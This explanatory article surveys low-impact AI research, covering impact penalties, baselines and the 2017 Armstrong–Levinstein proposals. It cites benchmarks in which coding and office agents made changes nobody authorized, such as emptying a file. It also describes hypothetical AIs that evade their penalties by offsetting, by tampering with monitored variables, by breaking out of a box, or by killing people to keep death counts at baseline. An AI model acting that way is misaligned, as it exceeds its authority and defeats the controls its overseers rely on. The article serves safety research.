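# Low-impact AI: the 2017 Armstrong–Levinstein proposals and the side-effect penalties that followed

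## Side effects and how an impact penalty works

Designers subtract an impact penalty from an AI agent's reward, and the penalty grows the more the agent changes the world. It is meant to limit side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task did not require. Armstrong and Levinstein, working at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out several versions of the idea in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed penalizing an agent for putting situations out of its reach. In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changes in how well it could pursue goals other than its own.

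### Agents, rewards and values

Most of this work uses the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical scores. The program is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment (where the robot stands, whether the vase is whole) and picks an action. It then receives a reward, a single number, and the environment moves to a new state.

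*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's 2018 textbook, states that the agent always learns to maximize its reward. Designers therefore have to choose rewards that the agent can maximize only by doing what they want. The chapter recommends rewarding the end, not the means. For example, a chess program should be rewarded for winning, because one rewarded for taking pieces might take them and lose the game. This advice is sensible for chess, but a household robot's reward that covers only the end leaves out everything the owner would like left alone.

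A no-op is the action of doing nothing for one time step. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as turning the agent off for that step. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is three steps away counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73.

The value of a state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. The value of an action is the total it can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Suppose rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, and a robot that sets off now will collect its reward of 1 after a delay of three steps. Setting off has a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73. The no-op delays the reward by one more step, so its value is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

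The value of a state depends on the reward function. Smashing a vase may leave a room's value unchanged under a reward for delivering boxes but reduce it to zero under a reward for putting flowers in that vase.

### Why the vase breaks

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the standard example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on moving the box, they wrote, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks, so the robot chooses its route to save time without regard for the vase. They wrote that a reward function covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" over the others. For an agent that maximizes such a reward, any gain on the task, however small, can outweigh any amount of damage elsewhere.

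Current AI agents do comparable things to files. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, gave coding agents built on language models 150 benign requests. One request was for a script that would append one file to another and renumber the lines, without appending the same content again on a second run. An agent met the last condition by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to change. On average the agents completed 95% of the tasks correctly, but only 37% both correctly and without the specific harm the researchers were testing for. Those rates don't apply to ordinary use, because every task came from a pool of requests that had already led weaker models to cause harm.

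*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, which are closer to routine office work but also contain traps. In 15.2% of runs, the model made a change the user had not authorized. In a typical case, the model replies to a customer's email as instructed but also comments on a linked internal ticket. Among runs that met the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%. Much of that came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked before acting; on unambiguous tasks, the rate was 4.1%. Neither benchmark traces the damage to a gap in a reward function, and language models learn from much more than a single task reward. These failures resemble the vase example in their outcome, since the agent finishes the job but damages something else along the way.

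### Listing harms, or pricing change

Amodei and colleagues doubted that designers could do much to prevent side effects by penalizing them one at a time in the reward function. With a negative reward for knocking over the vase, the robot might still short out a socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalize every possible disruption. Armstrong and Levinstein had the same worry about much more powerful systems. A designer who adds a clause against killing people then needs others about imprisonment, lost happiness and perceived liberty, and the list has to lengthen as the system's influence grows. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), in which Jan Leike and colleagues presented small simulated environments for testing agents, calls listing such constraints "labor-intensive and brittle".

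Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task may be. Designers find the task part relatively easy to specify, since the task is why they are building the agent. The environment part is harder because it has to cover everything else that could happen, so designers are likely to leave things out. A general impact penalty replaces the environment part with a coarse approximation, roughly "leave things as they are".

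Penalizing change is a good approximation to penalizing harm only if the status quo is mostly good. Amodei and colleagues suggested that the status quo may already reflect human preferences, in which case disrupting it will do harm on average. They also observed that side effects are similar across very different tasks (knocking over furniture is probably bad for most of them), which suggests that one penalty could serve many agents. Both points are about averages, and some side effects are welcome. Amodei and colleagues grant that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes, but a penalty on change itself would still penalize it.

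### The general formula

A rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would be simpler than a penalty, but it would forbid some tasks entirely, however high the reward for doing them. Krakovna and colleagues compare a robot that breaks a vase by walking through it with one that cracks eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible, so the rule would forbid both. But the first robot could have reached its destination without breaking anything by taking a little longer, while there is no way to make an omelette without breaking eggs. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, a plain-language post about the research, accordingly describes a side effect as a disruption that is unnecessary for the agent's objective.

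A penalty puts a price on the damage instead. At each time step t the agent receives

R(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁; bₜ₊₁)

where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that results. The baseline, bₜ₊₁, is the state with which the formula compares the actual one. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two into a number, and the weight λ (lambda) multiplies that number. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula has the same shape, with a utility function for the task in place of R.

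Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and loses 0.1 for the extra time it takes to go around the vase. Breaking the vase counts as a deviation of 1, which is penalized once, and λ is 0.5. Without the penalty, the shortcut scores 1 and the detour scores 0.9, so the agent breaks the vase. With the penalty, the shortcut scores 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the detour still scores 0.9, so the agent goes around the vase.

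Suppose an omelette needs three eggs, and each broken egg counts as a deviation of 1. The penalty for cooking is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the reward for the omelette is 5, cooking scores 3.5 and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent cooks. If the reward is 1, cooking scores −0.5, so the agent does nothing. An agent that cooks still has no reason to smash a bowl to save time worth 0.1, because the broken bowl is another deviation of 1 and would add 0.5 to the penalty.

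The agent's alternatives determine which damage it avoids, since no term in the formula marks damage as necessary or unnecessary. The agent avoids damage when doing so lowers its score by less than the penalty would, but it may accept damage that it can't avoid while doing the task. If the detour around the vase lowered the score by 0.6, it would score 0.4, less than the shortcut's 0.5, and the agent would take the shortcut and break the vase. Similarly, a task reward without an upper limit could outweigh the penalty for any amount of destruction, so Armstrong and Levinstein put a bound on the task's utility function and none on the penalty.

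Lindner and colleagues found that this form covers most proposals in the literature. The formula leaves three choices to the designer.

The simplest candidate for the baseline is the state of the environment when the agent began. Another is the state that would now hold had the agent done nothing. The 2017 paper uses a similar baseline, the world in which the AI never turns on. Comparison with inaction is still common, according to the survey of earlier work in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). However, Amodei and colleagues pointed out that suddenly stopping can be far from passive when a robot is carrying a heavy box.

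The size of a physical change is a poor guide to its importance, and a deviation measure depends heavily on how the designer describes the state. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is unchanging under one description and constantly changing under another. With the wrong description, the penalty might be larger for switching on a fan than for breaking a vase.

With the numbers above, the agent spares the vase if the penalty weight λ is above 0.1. It makes the omelette with a reward of 5 only if λ is below about 1.67, and the omelette with a reward of 1 only if λ is below about 0.33. These ranges overlap comfortably only because the example fixes every reward and deviation in advance, and a designer who cannot list the possible harms does not know these numbers.

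### Interference and offsetting

A poorly chosen baseline can fail to prevent damage. Worse, it can give an agent a reason to do harm where it would have had none without the penalty.

Interference means preventing changes that others or nature would have caused, in order to stay close to the baseline. It arises when the baseline is the starting state, because the penalty then rises with every change, whoever causes it. Turner and colleagues note that an agent could be penalized when the hands of a clock move. Krakovna gives the example of people eating. If a colleague eats a sandwich that was on their desk when the agent started work, the agent cannot restore the starting state. If the penalty measures how hard it is to return to that state, the agent does better by taking the sandwich before the colleague eats it, because it can then put the sandwich back.

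Comparing with inaction removes this incentive. The colleague would have eaten lunch even if the agent had done nothing, so the sandwich is gone in the baseline too and the agent isn't penalized for it. But this baseline introduces the other problem, offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own effects, including the wanted ones, to return to the baseline. Lindner and colleagues describe it as an agent that "covers up its tracks". Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that builds a car and then immediately takes it apart.

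The robot has an incentive to dismantle the car because it is rewarded only once, on completion, but penalized at every step the car exists. The finished car counts as a deviation because there would be no car if the robot had done nothing. Suppose the reward is 10, the deviation is 1, and λ is again 0.5. Ignoring discounting, the penalty is 0.5 per step, so after twenty steps the total penalty equals the reward. If the robot dismantles the car at once, it keeps most of the reward, but its owner is left without a car.

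Sometimes, though, an agent should undo the effects of its actions. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) mention a robot that has to open a door to fetch groceries, and whose owner will want it to close the door again.

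## Comparing the world with one in which the AI is never switched on

The 2017 baseline grew out of *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a post on the online forum LessWrong (Armstrong, 2012). Armstrong started from the idea that a very powerful AI's goals are the most important fact about any world that contains it. If the AI is going to fill the universe with paperclips, it hardly matters who wins the next presidential election. By contrast, a world with a low-impact AI should look much like one in which nobody had created it.

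### The master and the disciple

To make that comparison computable, Armstrong imagined two AIs, a master and a disciple. The master can act only once, by writing the disciple's source code. The code then passes along a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. If the code survives, the disciple goes to work in the world. The master predicts, for each program it might write, the future with the code intact and the future with it erased, and the penalty on that program depends on the difference between the two.

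In Armstrong's example, the master's utility rises with each paperclip up to a thousand and then stops rising, and the disciple it writes can freely use an open factory. A disciple that seized the country's steel supply might slightly raise the chance of reaching a thousand, but the future would be very different from the one without a disciple. The master therefore does better by writing a disciple that makes its paperclips and stops.

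The first successful use of a reduced-impact AI would change society however little the disciple AI did, because people would hear about it. Armstrong suggested that committing to run a million such experiments might make any single run unimportant, but he had no clear way to deal with the problem and set it aside.

Armstrong's institute, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had only recently turned to AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and for its first few years it worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), AI safety became a major focus after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI grew into its own book. The institute hired Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong's paper with Levinstein is dated 2015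 but appeared online only in May 2017. By then Armstrong was also affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley.

### The noisy wire

The proposal requires only one AI. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending its start signal along a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. They write X for the event that the signal gets through and starts the AI, and ¬X (not-X) for the event that the signal is blocked and the AI stays off. Once running, the AI estimates how likely various futures are given X and given ¬X. The penalty grows with the gap between the two sets of estimates, and the paper gives several ways to measure that gap.

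A running AI has strong evidence that X happened, but it can still calculate how likely other events would be given not-X. The probability of an event given not-X is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of not-X. Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a million, and the chance that it blocks the signal and a certain river floods is 0.2 in a million. The probability of a flood given not-X is then 0.2. If the gas blocked one signal in a thousand, both numbers would be a thousand times larger and the answer would still be 0.2. The designers, who want to use the AI, can therefore make X almost certain. They can't make it completely certain, because the calculation would then divide by zero.

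In a comment on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that conditioning on extremely improbable events can produce strange beliefs. Suppose the AI believes that the gas blocks one signal in a trillion, but sees a one-in-a-billion chance that it has misunderstood the physics and the gas blocks every signal. Given not-X, the misunderstanding is then a thousand times more likely than ordinary noise, so the AI would be comparing the actual world with one that obeys different physics. If the gas blocks one signal in a million, ordinary noise is a thousand times more likely than the misunderstanding, and the problem largely disappears.

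Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, and mention in a footnote that a causal comparison might be preferable. Conditional probability reflects what not-X is evidence for, as well as what it causes. If an engineer decided whether to start the AI, a decision not to start it might be a sign that the engineer had found a fault or that the money had run out. The world given not-X would then differ from the actual world in ways the AI had nothing to do with. Random noise in a gas is evidence of very little else, so if the noise decides whether the AI starts, the two comparisons should give similar answers.

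### When people try again

If the AI fails to start, its owners will probably press the button again. The world given not-X, in which the first signal fails, then contains the same AI started ten minutes later, so the penalty measures little more than the effect of that delay. An AI that took over a country might receive a low penalty, because it would have taken over the same country ten minutes later if the first signal had failed.

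Yudkowsky (2016), in *Low impact*, credits Armstrong with noticing a related problem with two AIs that share a task. If either fails to act, the other does all the work. Each AI measures its impact by comparing the actual world with one in which it did nothing. Because its partner would have done almost the same alone, each calculates an impact close to zero, even though together they may have changed a great deal.

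For the failed start, the paper refers to a method from Armstrong's post *Humans get different counterfactuals* (2015). The start signal first passes through stage Y, which blocks it 1% of the time, and then through stage X, which blocks it with a much smaller probability, ε. People can't tell which stage blocked the signal, so they assume it was Y. If ε is one in a million, they can be 99.99% sure of that. The AI, however, uses as its baseline only the case where X blocks the signal.

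People calmly accept a failure that had a 1% chance of happening, while a one-in-a-million failure might convince them that their whole understanding of the system is wrong. They also have reason to plan for a 1% failure, and Armstrong suggested that they could commit in advance to not simply trying again. The trick makes such commitments more likely but doesn't enforce them, and an owner who has paid for an AI has an obvious motive to break one. Armstrong also excluded cases in which not-X would be very dangerous.

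Another of Armstrong's posts, *Acausal trade barriers* (2015), proposes changing the AI's utility calculation by subtracting whatever the AI would expect to get if it never started. If someone else will give the AI ten paperclips whether or not it runs, those paperclips score 10 − 10 = 0. If the AI makes one paperclip that nobody else would have made, it scores 1 − 0 = 1. The paper suggests adapting the method so that the AI ignores later attempts to start it, but leaves the details for other work.

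### Never started, or started and idle

Even if nobody tries again, people may behave differently because they can see that the AI is running. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore put the AI in a sealed box so that people can't see whether it has started. Researchers usually propose boxes to keep an AI from acting on the outside world, but in the 2017 design the penalty is supposed to do that. Any visible impact should then come from the AI's decisions and not from its existence. The box can hide whether the AI has started only until the AI produces something for people to use.

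The box also makes the never-switched-on baseline more like the inaction baseline, in which the AI runs but takes only no-ops. Naiff and Goel treat the two as variants of one idea. They are the same in a simple simulation where nothing else reacts to whether the agent is running, but they can differ in a home. Suppose a family buys a cleaning robot. If it fails to start, they return it and clean the house themselves. If it starts but stands still, they wait for it to begin, and the dust builds up. The inaction baseline is therefore a dusty house, and a robot that does nothing has no impact. Compared with the never-switched-on baseline, which is a clean house, the idle robot has an impact that it could reduce by cleaning.

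Under the never-switched-on baseline, an AI may be penalized even for doing nothing, but its designers don't have to decide what doing nothing means. Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string for an AI that produces text, but the choice is harder for a robot holding something heavy. Not-X, the AI never being switched on, is a physical event, and the designers only need the AI to identify it correctly in its model of the world. Armstrong expected this to be much easier than solving the problems with other ways of defining an alternative world.

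Not-X also differs from the AI's absence. An AI might start a large project and then delete itself before the project changes the world. The project still counts towards the AI's impact because the signal got through. A reply in the comments on *Acausal trade barriers* makes this point by distinguishing an agent that nobody created from one that no longer exists.

### The butterfly objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in the first comment on the 2012 post that the penalty would produce the opposite of a cautious AI. The weather is chaotic, so even switching a transistor will eventually change where storms form. An AI that has to keep the world close to how it would have been without the AI would therefore find differences everywhere. Yudkowsky predicted that it would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel them. He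 wrote that giving an AI a huge penalty to minimize over the whole world looked like a recipe for something that would "exert lots and lots of power".

The main reply came from a commenter whom others in the thread call Paul, presumably Paul Christiano, since Armstrong thanks Christiano at the top of the post. He first argued that if the task is worth at most 1 and the AI can always do nothing, it won't choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. A penalty that reliably exceeded 1 for massive nanotechnology would therefore rule out Yudkowsky's scenario.

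That argument works only if doing nothing carries a low penalty. Suppose an AI has already caused a change that will bring a penalty of 3, and that a drastic intervention would cancel the change with a penalty of only 1. Doing nothing now carries the larger penalty, so the AI intervenes. If transistors alone caused changes that large, every AI would be in this position from the moment it started.

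Christiano's second argument was that unpredictable effects don't count toward the penalty, because it compares probabilities. If the AI estimates a 10% chance of a hurricane in Florida next year whether or not it is switched on, the difference is zero. The weather in the two worlds will still diverge, and if the outcomes are independent, there is an 18% chance that a hurricane strikes in only one of them. A penalty based on that 18% would punish the AI for effects that nobody could predict. Armstrong's post avoids this by having the AI estimate each probability separately and then subtract.

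To show how little a small cause matters to such estimates, Christiano imagined a hurricane that strikes if an odd number of a million small events occur. If even one of those events is a fair coin toss, the chance of a hurricane is 50% whether or not the AI causes one of the others. Even if the AI could predict each of the other events with 90% confidence, and there were only twenty of them, changing its own action would shift the probability of a hurricane by about one percentage point. With a hundred other events, the shift would be about two in ten billion.

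The 2017 paper takes the same approach. In its example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because the AI serves apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed the result, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count that as high impact, because many small things could have swung such a close election. They ask which changes the AI could have predicted.

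In *Low impact*, Yudkowsky worries that this confuses what happens with what the AI knows. But the AI's ignorance would hide harm from the penalty only if the penalty left out quantities that the AI can predict. An AI that released poison might not know whom it would harm, but it could still predict that more people would fall ill, and a penalty that included the number of illnesses would reflect the increase. A penalty that included the probability of a hurricane would likewise reflect one that the AI caused on purpose, since that probability would rise from 10% to nearly 100%.

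Effects the AI does foresee are the harder problem, and most of the later comments are about them. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that answers a mathematical question with "yes". The person who reads the answer sneezes, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realizes this, breaks out, and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can. Christiano objected that no realistic AI could trace a hurricane to a sneeze.

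A commenter, wedrifid, replied with a more plausible example, in which the AI's answer amounts to the proof of a theorem that the AI foresees will lead to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Saying nothing doesn't help, because silence would suggest that the answer matters. Every option has a large and foreseeable effect, so the AI has a reason to limit that effect by force. Yudkowsky added a smaller case in which an answer leads a researcher to end a relationship and the AI does everything it can to reunite the couple.

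Christiano responded by narrowing the task so that the penalty would cover only the world outside the box for the next hour. After thirty minutes, the operators would destroy everything in the box except a small memory register, which they would read once the hour was over. The AI would then have no reason to prevent what people later did with its answer. Yudkowsky asked whether the impact penalty contributed anything to this design, or whether the safety came from the one-hour horizon, the small output and the destroyed computer. Christiano replied that the penalty was a way of formalizing "stay in the box" and that he had only meant to show that butterfly effects were no obstacle to it. He was more doubtful than Armstrong that a low-impact AI could do useful work in the wider world.

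The reply about prediction answers the original objection, because an AI has no reason to try to control the weather to cancel differences it can't foresee. It doesn't make the baseline safe, though, since a useful AI has foreseeable effects and a more capable one foresees more of them. Another commenter pointed out that massive countermeasures would be a huge change, so it might be simpler for the AI to switch itself off. This counts against the most extreme scenarios, but switching off doesn't undo an effect already under way, and a quiet countermeasure might be penalized less than the effect it cancels.

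### Offsetting under this baseline

These countermeasures are examples of offsetting. Armstrong and Levinstein don't use the term, but the incentive to offset follows from their baseline and doesn't require chaos or nanotechnology.

Suppose a vase is about to fall from a shelf, and an AI receives a reward of 1 for catching it. If the AI had never started, the vase would have broken, so a whole vase is a deviation from the baseline. Let the deviation be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, and let λ be 0.5. The AI can do nothing, catch the vase and leave it whole, or catch it and smash it an hour and a half later. Its score depends on when the penalty compares the two worlds.

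| When the worlds are compared | Do nothing | Catch and leave whole | Catch, then smash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, just after the catch | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Once, a day later | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Every hour for a day | 0 | −11 | 0.5 |
| Once, after the vase would have broken anyway | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the only comparison comes just after the AI catches the vase, smashing it gains nothing, because the penalty has already been applied. The AI can avoid the penalty by smashing the vase if the only comparison comes a day later. Hourly comparisons create the strongest incentive to smash it, since an intact vase adds a penalty of 0.5 each time, or 12 over the day. An AI that couldn't smash the vase would let it fall in the first place, because doing nothing scores 0 and keeping the vase whole scores −11.

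The 2017 formula has a single penalty term and no general rule about when to compare the worlds. One version of the penalty compares them at a later date, perhaps fifty years after the signal. That might remove the incentive to smash a vase that wouldn't have lasted that long. It wouldn't help with a rescued child, who may well be alive in fifty years and have children. An early comparison can miss later effects. Christiano conceded that under his one-hour penalty, an AI could send out agents that waited an hour before taking over the world, though he thought it would struggle to do so without some predictable effect on the world outside the box.

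Comparing whole histories would give a different result. If the history includes when the vase broke, smashing it later can't restore the match with a world in which it broke on the first day. The AI would then gain by smashing it only if the penalty treats a vase that breaks a day late as closer to the baseline than one that never breaks.

The example also relies on a reward that the AI keeps after smashing the vase. The task utility in the 2017 paper could instead depend on the vase being whole at the end of the day. With a single comparison at that point, leaving it whole would score 0.5, and smashing it would score 0. The AI would then have a reason to keep the vase whole, but the utility function would not stop it from undoing the consequences of saving the vase. Yudkowsky's example in *Low impact* is an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the annual number of deaths where it would have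 been without the cure. The task utility rewards the cure, so the AI has no reason to withdraw it and instead lowers its penalty by killing other people.

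## How the 2017 paper measures the difference between two worlds

Every action affects everything at least slightly. In *Low impact*, Yudkowsky points out that the gravity of a twitching thumb eventually exerts a tiny force on atoms across the galaxy. A penalty on the number of things an AI affects would therefore be at its maximum for every plan, so it wouldn't change which plan the AI chose. Testing might not reveal the problem, because a weak AI's crude model of the world includes few links between its actions and anything else, and the penalty still favors cautious plans. Once the model includes enough physics to show that the AI's actions affect everything, the penalty stops making a difference, perhaps when the AI is already too capable to shut down.

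Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge. They write that it matters little whether the atoms of the US president are slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been. A deviation measure should ignore such differences, as well as unforeseeable effects, such as the apricot breakfast's effect on the election.

Unforeseeable effects don't change the predicted probabilities, so comparing probabilities leaves them out. But comparing the probabilities of exact worlds doesn't work, because a complete description of a world includes whether the AI is running, which makes every such world impossible either given X (the start signal gets through) or given ¬X (it doesn't). The paper therefore proposes several ways to compare the two sets of predictions in less detail.

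### Sorting worlds into cells

The most concrete proposal is coarse graining, which puts two worlds in the same cell if they match on every variable in a long list. The designers first divide continuous quantities such as air pressure into ranges, and values in the same range count as a match. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. *The mathematics of reduced impact* had already suggested ticket prices for travelling circuses and the quantity of pesticide used on strawberries. The 2017 proposal calls for millions or even billions of variables, as varied as possible, so that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them.

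The AI only estimates how likely each cell is given X and given ¬X, so nobody has to measure these variables. Their definitions can also be rough. For example, designers could define the Shanghai closing numbers as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire might carry only noise, but the same definition would still sort the worlds with and without the AI. Designers do have to exclude variables that would reveal whether the AI was running, such as its own electricity consumption. A whole county's consumption is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

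The deviation is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

d = max over cells C of |P(C | X) − P(C | ¬X)|

Suppose there are only two variables, whether a river floods this year and whether share prices end the year up or down, which together define four cells. An AI could make some paperclips and stop, which barely affects the economy, or it could take over the economy, which guarantees that prices rise but has no effect on the river.

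| Cell | AI never starts | Makes paperclips and stops | Takes over the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flood, prices up | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| No flood, prices down | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Flood, prices up | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Flood, prices down | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Largest difference | | 0.01 | 0.32 |

Suppose the task utility is 0.95 for the modest plan and 1 for the takeover, with λ = 0.5. The modest plan scores 0.95 − 0.005 = 0.945 and the takeover scores 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, so the AI chooses the modest plan and stops after making its paperclips.

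The penalty applies whether the AI takes over by itself or builds another machine to do it. Naiff and Goel count this as an advantage of measuring the state of the world rather than the agent's own abilities. The paper's general formula sets no upper limit on the penalty, but with this measure the penalty can't exceed λ, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Only a large enough λ therefore stops an AI from accepting a large impact in exchange for a large gain on its task.

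Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the variables to any values it liked. They want the penalty to stop it before it gets that far. In 2012, Armstrong thought it more plausible that an AI would tamper with whatever reports the variables to it. He hoped that with enough varied measurements, the AI would decide that the small gain on a limited task wasn't worth the risk of tampering. In the 2017 paper, he and Levinstein likewise expect additional variables to make the penalty much harder to get around, because the AI has to satisfy all the constraints at once and the number of cells grows exponentially. Three hundred yes-or-no variables define about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cells.

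### A disaster that the maximum barely registers

That growth in the number of cells weakens the maximum. The following calculation is not in the paper, but it uses only the formula above.

Suppose there are twenty yes-or-no variables, which define 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cells. One variable is whether anybody is alive fifty years from now. The other nineteen are whether the air pressure in Dhaka is above its usual level on nineteen widely spaced days, and they are as unpredictable as coin tosses with or without the AI. If the AI never starts, people are certain to be alive, and the probability spreads evenly over the 524,288 cells that contain people. If the AI kills everyone, all the probability moves to the other 524,288 cells and again spreads evenly.

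The two distributions have no cells in common, but the deviation is only 1/524,288, or about 0.0000019, because each cell's probability has changed by only that much. With λ = 0.5, the penalty for killing everyone is about a millionth of the reward for completing a task worth 1. Raising the penalty to 1 would require λ = 524,288, at which the modest plan in the four-cell example would incur a penalty of more than 5,000. Each additional day of Dhaka weather halves the deviation again.

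Killing everyone would also affect many other variables, such as share prices and electricity consumption, but adding those to the list wouldn't help, because the nineteen unpredictable variables are enough to keep every cell's probability below 0.000002. The maximum would be large only if the AI also made the weather predictable. If it fixed all twenty variables, a single cell would have a probability of 1 and the deviation would be close to 1. The measure is therefore sensitive to an AI that forces the world into one particular state, but not to one that changes the most important variable and leaves the rest to chance. The paper mentions that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work, but doesn't specify any.

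The 2012 post suggested adding up the differences over all cells. In the Dhaka example the sum is 1,048,576 × 1/524,288 = 2, the highest possible value, and it stays at 2 however many days of weather the designers add. In the four-cell example it is 0.02 for the modest plan and 0.8 for the takeover. Half the sum is called the total variation distance. It equals the largest change in the probability of any group of cells, whereas the 2017 measure is the largest change in any single cell. In the Dhaka example, "people are alive" is a group of half the cells, and its probability falls from 1 to 0.

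But a trivial change can also bring the sum to its limit of 2. Suppose the first variable is whether a certain park bench is green or pink, and the AI paints the bench. The sum is again 2. With billions of variables on the list, almost any useful plan is likely to change at least one of them for certain. The AI then incurs no further penalty for anything else it does, including killing everyone.

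Naiff and Goel take a maximum over variables instead of cells. For each possible outcome, they find the variable whose value differs most from the baseline, and then they average those differences. If 1 means that people are alive and 0 means that they aren't, killing everyone produces a deviation of 1. Because the averaging comes last, the measure also counts unpredictable weather. If Dhaka's weather develops independently in the two worlds, at least one of the nineteen readings is almost certain to differ, so an AI that does nothing also has a deviation close to 1. Designers could avoid this by comparing each variable's probability separately, which would give 0 for the weather and 1 for both the people and the bench.

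### How much the news would matter

To distinguish people from benches, a measure needs some information about what matters. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals takes it from a large set of utility functions. If a high-impact AI has started, that news says far more about the future than most facts do. The news that a low-impact AI has started should not stand out. The formula is

d = max over u in U and S ⊂ F of |E(u | S, X) − E(u | S, ¬X)|

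where E is an expected value, U is the set of utility functions, F is a large set of facts compatible with both X and ¬X, and S is any selection of those facts. The paper suggests having the AI, or some other superintelligence, choose U so that it probably includes everything people do or might care about. The designers would then add other functions as a precaution and remove any that depend directly on whether the AI started. Attainable utility preservation relies on a similar set of goals.

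In the Dhaka example, let one function in U be 1 if people are alive and 0 otherwise. Killing everyone lowers its expected value from 1 to 0, so the deviation is at least 1 no matter how many weather variables there are.

The facts in S reveal effects that would otherwise cancel out. Suppose a town's mayor is equally likely to win or lose an election, and an AI will enrich the town if the mayor wins and ruin it if the mayor loses. Without the AI, the town's utility is 0.5. With the AI, it will be 0.9 or 0.1, which also averages 0.5, so the deviation appears to be zero. Given that the mayor wins, the deviation is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

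The facts also bring back the breakfast problem. One fact might be that the other voters are evenly split. Given that fact, the voter who ate the apricots decides the election, and whether the AI was there to serve them matters a great deal to anyone who cares who wins. The formula takes the maximum over all selections of facts, so it will use this one. The designers would have to keep such facts out of F, and the paper gives no rule for doing so.

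Taking the maximum over U causes a similar problem. If U is very broad, it might contain a function that depends only on the color of the bench, and painting the bench would then produce as large a deviation as killing everyone. The designers also need to put the utility functions on a common scale, because multiplying one by a thousand makes its deviation a thousand times larger without changing the preferences it represents.

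The measure is meant to compare news of the AI with other news, but the formula has no term for how much other facts matter. Armstrong tried to include one in *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He first considered compressing all the evidence to remove repetition, then comparing X with a typical piece of what was left. But in a complete record of the world, no piece is obviously more informative than another. The name of the next US president seems more important than the species of a plant in his garden, but a different species would disturb the particles around it differently and, within eight minutes, change the positions of atoms in the sun.

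Armstrong preferred to track how the AI changes the relative importance of other facts. In an ordinary year, the president's name matters more than the fact that a certain intricate pattern of lights and sounds could hack a human mind. If a superintelligent AI plans to take over that year, the fact about the pattern matters more. An AI penalized for such reversals would have to take over using only facts that were going to be important anyway, which he thought would be immensely difficult. But he admitted that he had no clear way to measure a fact's importance.

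### Traces after fifty years

Armstrong and Levinstein propose judging an AI's impact by whether anyone could tell fifty years later that it had run. They argue that if someone lived in nineteenth-century London, but nobody today can tell from all the surviving evidence whether that person existed, then the person's impact was very low.

The AI can't inspect the future, so it estimates what a reasoner with unlimited computing power would conclude from the data available then. At first the paper requires that this reasoner find the future equally likely given X and given ¬X. But with access to all the data, such a reasoner might detect any AI, however careful. The final version therefore measures how much data the reasoner needs. It takes a random share of the data, written ρ (rho), and looks for the smallest share that is enough to tell the two cases apart:

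score = smallest ρ for which E[P(data | X) / P(data | ¬X)] > 10, or the same with X and ¬X exchanged

In other words, the data must on average be more than ten times as likely in one case as in the other. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that ten is somewhat arbitrary.

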